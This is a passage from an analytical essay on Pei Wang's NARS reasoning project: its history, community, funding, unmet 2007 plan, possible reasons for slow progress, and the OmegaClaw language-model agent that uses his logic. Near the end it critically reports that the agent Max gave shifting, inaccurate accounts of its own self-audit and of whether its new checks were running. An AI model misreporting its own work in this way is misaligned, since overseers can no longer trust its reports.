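| 2006 | He publishes *Rigid Flexibility*, a book on the whole project |
| January 2008 | OpenNARS begins as an open-source project |
| 2013 | He publishes *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, a book on the logic |
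| By 2021 | Outside researchers are testing ONA, Hammer and Lofthouse's more practical version |
| 2025 | A second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* comes out |
| 2026 | Wang publishes *Intelligence Theory* in Chinese, and a language-model agent called OmegaClaw uses his logic |

In the five years between Indiana and Temple, Wang worked for four companies and kept working on NARS alongside these jobs. *Demo available* (Wang, 1998) announced a demonstration, a 46-kilobyte Java program that people could run in a web browser. The version in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)* (Wang, 2000) let users write their own examples and watch the system's internal process as it answered questions. According to Temple University's *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, the 2006 book describes version 4.3.

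OpenNARS has since gone through many versions. In *Implementations and Demonstrations*, Wang still recommends an old one, 1.5.7, to beginners. That version covers the first six layers of the logic and comes with documentation and working examples. OpenNARS is sometimes called "OpenNARS for Research" to distinguish it from ONA. Its aim is still to explain reasoning, learning and planning with one theory.

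### A conference and a journal

Wang also helped create the research community in which he presents most of his work. He helped organize a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and edited the resulting book with Ben Goertzel. He then helped organize the first AGI conference, in Memphis in 2008, co-chaired its program committee and co-edited its proceedings. In 2013 he chaired the conference in Beijing. He is also vice chair of the AGI Society and was the founding chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, according to *Pei Wang*, a profile by Digital Futures, a Stockholm research center where he spent two periods in 2022 and 2023.

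These institutions gave NARS an audience that took its goal seriously, but they may also have limited its audience to people who already shared that goal. Wang's publication list includes 40 conference and workshop papers since 2008, 28 of which appeared at the AGI conferences or their workshops.

Wang published some of his work in mainstream AI venues. He presented papers at the field's main conference on uncertainty in 1993 and 1994, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published his critique of Bayesianism in 2004. But few people joined the project as a result. In his thesis, Wang wrote that he had pursued his ideas for more than ten years "without major signs of acceptance from the AI community".

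### How small is small?

An older web page for the Temple group, then called the Philly AGI Team, lists six people, including Wang and Hammer. The group, now the Temple AGI Team, meets on Zoom every Wednesday and invites outsiders to join. In August 2025, Wang and two Temple colleagues ran a three-hour workshop on NARS at the AGI conference in Reykjavík, according to Temple University.

Students also contribute. Projects in Temple University's AGI course, *CIS 5590.004 / CIS 4360* (2026), included NARS programs for recommending medical diagnoses and choosing basketball players. Other projects examined whether scaling is enough for AGI or whether step-by-step prompting helps.

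Information about funding is scarce. Technical.ly, a technology news site, reported a grant from Future AI, a company in Washington, D.C., but did not give the amount. Members of the NARS team met the company at an AGI conference and became consultants on its technology. Peter Isaev, a team member, said the company's technology is very different from NARS, but that the AGI community is so small that people look for common ground to continue their research. Cisco also paid for some of the experiments with NARS. Both companies had their own products to develop, so their money did not necessarily support work on the core design.

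Outside users who have published results include researchers in Stockholm and Reykjavík, engineers at Cisco and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and independent programmers such as Brady. Their work shows that people other than Wang can run and modify the programs, but the list is short for software that has been freely available since 2008.

Citations give a somewhat better impression. *Wang, Pei*, a page on the scientist-ranking site TopSciNet, lists 857 citations in its 2025 data, or 547 excluding self-citations. His h-index is 15, meaning 15 of his papers have at least 15 citations each. The site ranks him 9,899th of 458,615 researchers in AI and image processing, within the top 3 percent. These figures come from an automatic count, which may confuse him with other researchers of the same name. dblp, a computer science bibliography, numbers the people called Pei Wang up to at least 18.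 Even if the count is right, it doesn't show how many people would work on the project, because citing a paper takes far less effort than joining.

### The plan of 2007

In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* (2007), Wang set out four stages for completing NARS. He wrote that the first three were mostly finished and that the last should take "a few years". The stages correspond roughly to the nine layers of NAL:

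| Stage in 2007 | Layers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reasoning | 1 | In use in OpenNARS and ONA |
| First-order reasoning, with compound terms and relations | 2–4 | In use in both |
| Higher-order reasoning, about statements and with variables | 5–6 | In use in both, though ONA restricts some of it |
| Procedural reasoning, about time, actions and goals | 7–9 | Layers 7 and 8 are in use in both, but ONA lacks layer 9, self-monitoring |

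Wang nearly kept to his schedule in his written work, since his 2010 specification and 2013 book together cover the fourth stage. He has continued to develop self-monitoring, and he spoke about self-control in NARS at the 2025 workshop.

The 2007 plan was less realistic about control. It has no separate stage for developing the control mechanism, which chooses the task and belief to process next. Instead, Wang wrote that he would revise memory and control at the end of each stage to handle whatever had been added to the logic. In October 2020, Wang and colleagues still counted control as unfinished. The plan also called for thorough testing and tuning before NARS would count as a finished general-purpose reasoning system, and that isn't possible while the control mechanism keeps changing.

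Wang also proposed six extensions. He considered them optional because a system could be intelligent without any of them.

| Extension | Plan in 2007 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and effectors | Connect devices that NARS can operate | Prototypes with cameras and simulated radar, where other software interprets the data |
| Natural languages | Let NARS learn grammar and vocabulary from experience | Small demonstrations of learning grammar rules, and separate software for translating English |
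| Education | Supply knowledge from databases, the internet and tutors | No broadly educated NARS yet |
| Socialization | Let several copies communicate, cooperate and compete | Still mainly a proposal |
| Hardware | Give concepts their own processors, which would work in parallel | The programs run on ordinary computers |
| Evolution | Let a genetic algorithm search for better designs | The team discussed related methods in 2017 |

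The project's biggest change of direction is in how it handles natural language. Wang's original idea was that NARS would learn English the way it learns everything else. It would represent a word and the thing it stands for as separate terms, and collect evidence about how often people use the word for that thing. It would try to understand a sentence as a whole, as with a proverb, and break it into phrases only if that failed. Gabriel and Wang instead want a language model to translate English into Narsese so that ONA can do the reasoning. This may produce a useful program sooner, but it leaves open whether NARS could have learned English itself.

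Judging by their titles, none of the papers on Wang's publication list is mainly about socialization, special hardware or evolution in NARS. This is consistent with his aim of finishing the core first. It also means the project has barely started on several things that would show what a finished core can do.

### Slow by design

Wang chose a method that tends to be slow. In the 2007 plan he calls it "minimalism", which means that he tries to make as few assumptions as possible and does not try to maximize the system's performance. Each stage builds on the one before, so he can test the theory on a simple system before making it more complicated. He also chose this method because small steps with clear aims cost little.

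Wang built NARS on a single theory, although combining the best available programs for vision, planning and language might have produced quicker results. He argues that such programs are hard to combine because they rest on different theories, so one may misinterpret another's data. It is also difficult to find out why a combined system fails, whereas researchers can at least learn something about a single theory when a system based on it fails. In 2007 he conceded that it was too early to decide between the two approaches.

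The incremental method explains why the early stages took so long, but not the delay since then. Wang had specified the fourth stage within a few years, as planned. If the order of the work were the only cause, the control mechanism should have stabilized once the logic did.

### Too few people and too little money

Another explanation is that nobody has had enough time. Wang holds a non-tenure-track teaching position at Temple. In the preface to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes his career goal as two books, one conceptual and one technical, and a piece of software. He alternates among the three, "whenever I find time". He circulated earlier versions of the conceptual book among friends in 1985, 1991 and 2000.

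The project also has so few developers that one person's change of job can affect it greatly. Hammer, ONA's main developer, now works for the AI organization SingularityNET.

A shortage of people would slow down work on both the logic and the control mechanism, yet only the logic became stable. Wang's supporters can reply that control had to wait for the logic. Control may also need far more experiments. A logician can check a truth function with pencil and paper, but testing a strategy for managing a large memory requires a large memory, suitable tasks and many runs. If so, a small group could finish the logic and still be unable to finish control.

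Lack of computing power is a weaker explanation for the slow progress. Wang wrote in 2007 that existing computers were sufficient to implement NARS fully, though special hardware would make it faster.

### A field that went elsewhere

Neural networks have taken most of the attention, money and students in AI since the 2010s. Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and they are not based on Wang's theory. An ambitious student who wants to work on AGI therefore has an obvious alternative to NARS. In a talk abstract, Wang presents NARS as a fundamentally different vision of AGI from the one that language models imply. He adds that after twenty years of using the term "AGI", researchers still disagree about the field's goal.

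This explains the recent difficulty in recruiting better than it explains the early years. Wang was already writing about the lack of acceptance in 1995, long before the deep learning boom. He then disagreed mainly with other researchers who used logic, because he rejected their standards of truth and validity. When logic later went out of fashion, he was out of favor again. In 2007 he listed common objections to reasoning systems, including that logic is too rigid and that decades of research on reasoning had produced unpromising results. He replied that these objections apply to predicate logic and its variants, not to every possible logic. He may be right, but someone choosing a research topic might not look closely enough to notice the difference.

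### No result that others had to explain

Researchers will often try an unfamiliar method if it does something theirs cannot, but NARS has not been shown to do this. Its published tests are mostly small, and where ONA outperformed other systems, those systems were usually simple or at a disadvantage.

Wang never aimed for record scores. He points out that Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, yet many people do not consider it intelligent because it can do little besides play chess. A NARS program tuned to win at one game would have the same problem. But a striking result, even one that does not measure intelligence, can give outsiders a reason to spend months learning an unfamiliar notation and sponsors a reason to fund the work.

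This explanation is hard to separate from the shortage of people, because a small group cannot easily produce an impressive demonstration, and without one it tends to stay small. If a well-funded team worked on NARS for several years and succeeded, that would suggest that resources had been the main problem, while another set of small demonstrations would suggest a more fundamental problem.

### A flaw in the approach

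The explanation least welcome to Wang is that one general mechanism cannot do everything he asks of it. Earlier attempts to cover most of AI with a single technique failed. Wang cites the General Problem Solver, which treated every problem as a search, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which relied on parallel inference. He considers these failures inconclusive because the projects' designers may have chosen the wrong aim or technique. This fairly answers the general argument against relying on a single technique, but it does not show that his own technique is the right one.

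If there is a flaw, the evidence suggests it is in the control mechanism. In the shop-shelf test, engineers had to add a separate program to direct the system's attention. ONA's developers dropped parts of the original control mechanism and later restricted ONA's general reasoning. In both projects, skilled people with a practical goal worked around the general mechanism instead of making it work at a larger scale.

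This does not prove that the general mechanism cannot work, because an engineer with a deadline will take a shortcut even if a better solution exists. Tests with more and more irrelevant beliefs in memory would help settle the question. If the number of steps needed for an answer grew slowly, either already or after modest changes to the control mechanism, lack of development would be the better explanation. If every version needed people to select the relevant beliefs beforehand, that would be evidence against the theory itself, because Wang designed NARS to deal with more information than it can process.

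The available evidence suggests that the slow pace up to about 2013 came largely from Wang's method and working conditions, and that the turn to neural networks made it harder to attract help afterward. These factors don't explain why control in particular remains unfinished. Either it needs more work than a group this size can do, or it cannot work in the form Wang proposes, and nobody has yet run the experiments that would show which is true.

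### OmegaClaw

In 2026, part of NARS was put to a new use in OmegaClaw, an agent that relies on a language model. Goertzel recounts in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that he challenged Hammer to make an improved version of OpenClaw, a program in which a language model operates a computer and uses the internet. Hammer wrote the first couple of hundred lines of OmegaClaw in MeTTa, the programming language of the AGI project Hyperon.

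OmegaClaw runs in a loop. It receives a message, the language model chooses among the available skills, the program carries out the choice, and the result goes back to the model for the next turn. Skills include searching the web, running commands, storing memories and formal reasoning. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide on Fetch.ai's website, the language model directs two reasoning engines, NAL and Goertzel's Probabilistic Logic Networks.

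For example, the model might read in one message that a supplier is usually late and in another that a delivery depends on this supplier. It could pass both statements to NAL with their truth values and receive a conclusion with a frequency and a confidence. The calculation would follow Wang's rules, but the model would have chosen the premises and estimated how well supported they were. If it chose badly, the conclusion would be useless even though NAL had derived it correctly.

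| | NARS | OmegaClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What chooses the next step | Priorities that the system adjusts with experience | A language model |
| Where most knowledge comes from | The system's own experience | The language model's training, plus stored memories |
| Role of NAL | The basis of all reasoning | One of two engines the model can call |
| When the system works | Continuously | By default, up to 50 turns after a new message, then one turn every ten minutes |

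OmegaClaw borrows Wang's way of weighing evidence but not his theory of how a mind should manage its time. In 2007, Wang imagined NARS as an "intelligent operating system" that would use other programs as tools. In OmegaClaw, by contrast, the language model is in charge and uses NAL as a tool. This may be sensible, because a language model can often guess which facts are relevant, which is the hardest part for NARS. But if OmegaClaw succeeds, that will be evidence that NAL's rules are useful, not evidence for Wang's claim that one mechanism can do everything. Hyperon also includes a separate program that is closer to the original NARS design. Hyperon's *About MeTTa NARS* describes this program as an open-ended reasoning system grounded in the agent's own experience.

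The best-known reports about OmegaClaw are anecdotes. Goertzel describes a conversation with its first agent, Max Botnick, about a mathematical paper on honesty that Goertzel had produced with several language models. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies. Max cited an earlier audit of seven of its beliefs about itself, five of which had turned out to be inflated. Goertzel agreed and added a section on compulsory checks that compare beliefs from different contexts. A few days later, Max reported that it had built software for such checks.

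The objection is good, but the story is weak evidence about NAL. Language models can criticize a paper without a separate logic engine, and Goertzel did not compare Max with a version that lacked one. Max also changed its account of the audit. It first wrote that a colleague's challenge had exposed the five inflated beliefs, and later that the colleague had caught two of the seven. In his subtitle, Goertzel says that the agent "reprogrammed itself", but Max wrote that the new checks were not running in its main loop.

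Goertzel warns against overselling the episode. He calls Max "totally not human-level AGI" and says it makes fairly light use of symbolic reasoning and lacks sophisticated inference control. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he describes a plan, discussed the day after the AGI-26 conference, to measure a group of OmegaClaw agents on a battery of tests and improve them step by step. He rejects tuning dozens of AI components at once because the problem would become intractable, an argument that resembles Wang's old warning about combining separate programs. The same tests could show what NAL contributes if the developers ran each agent with and without the logic engine.
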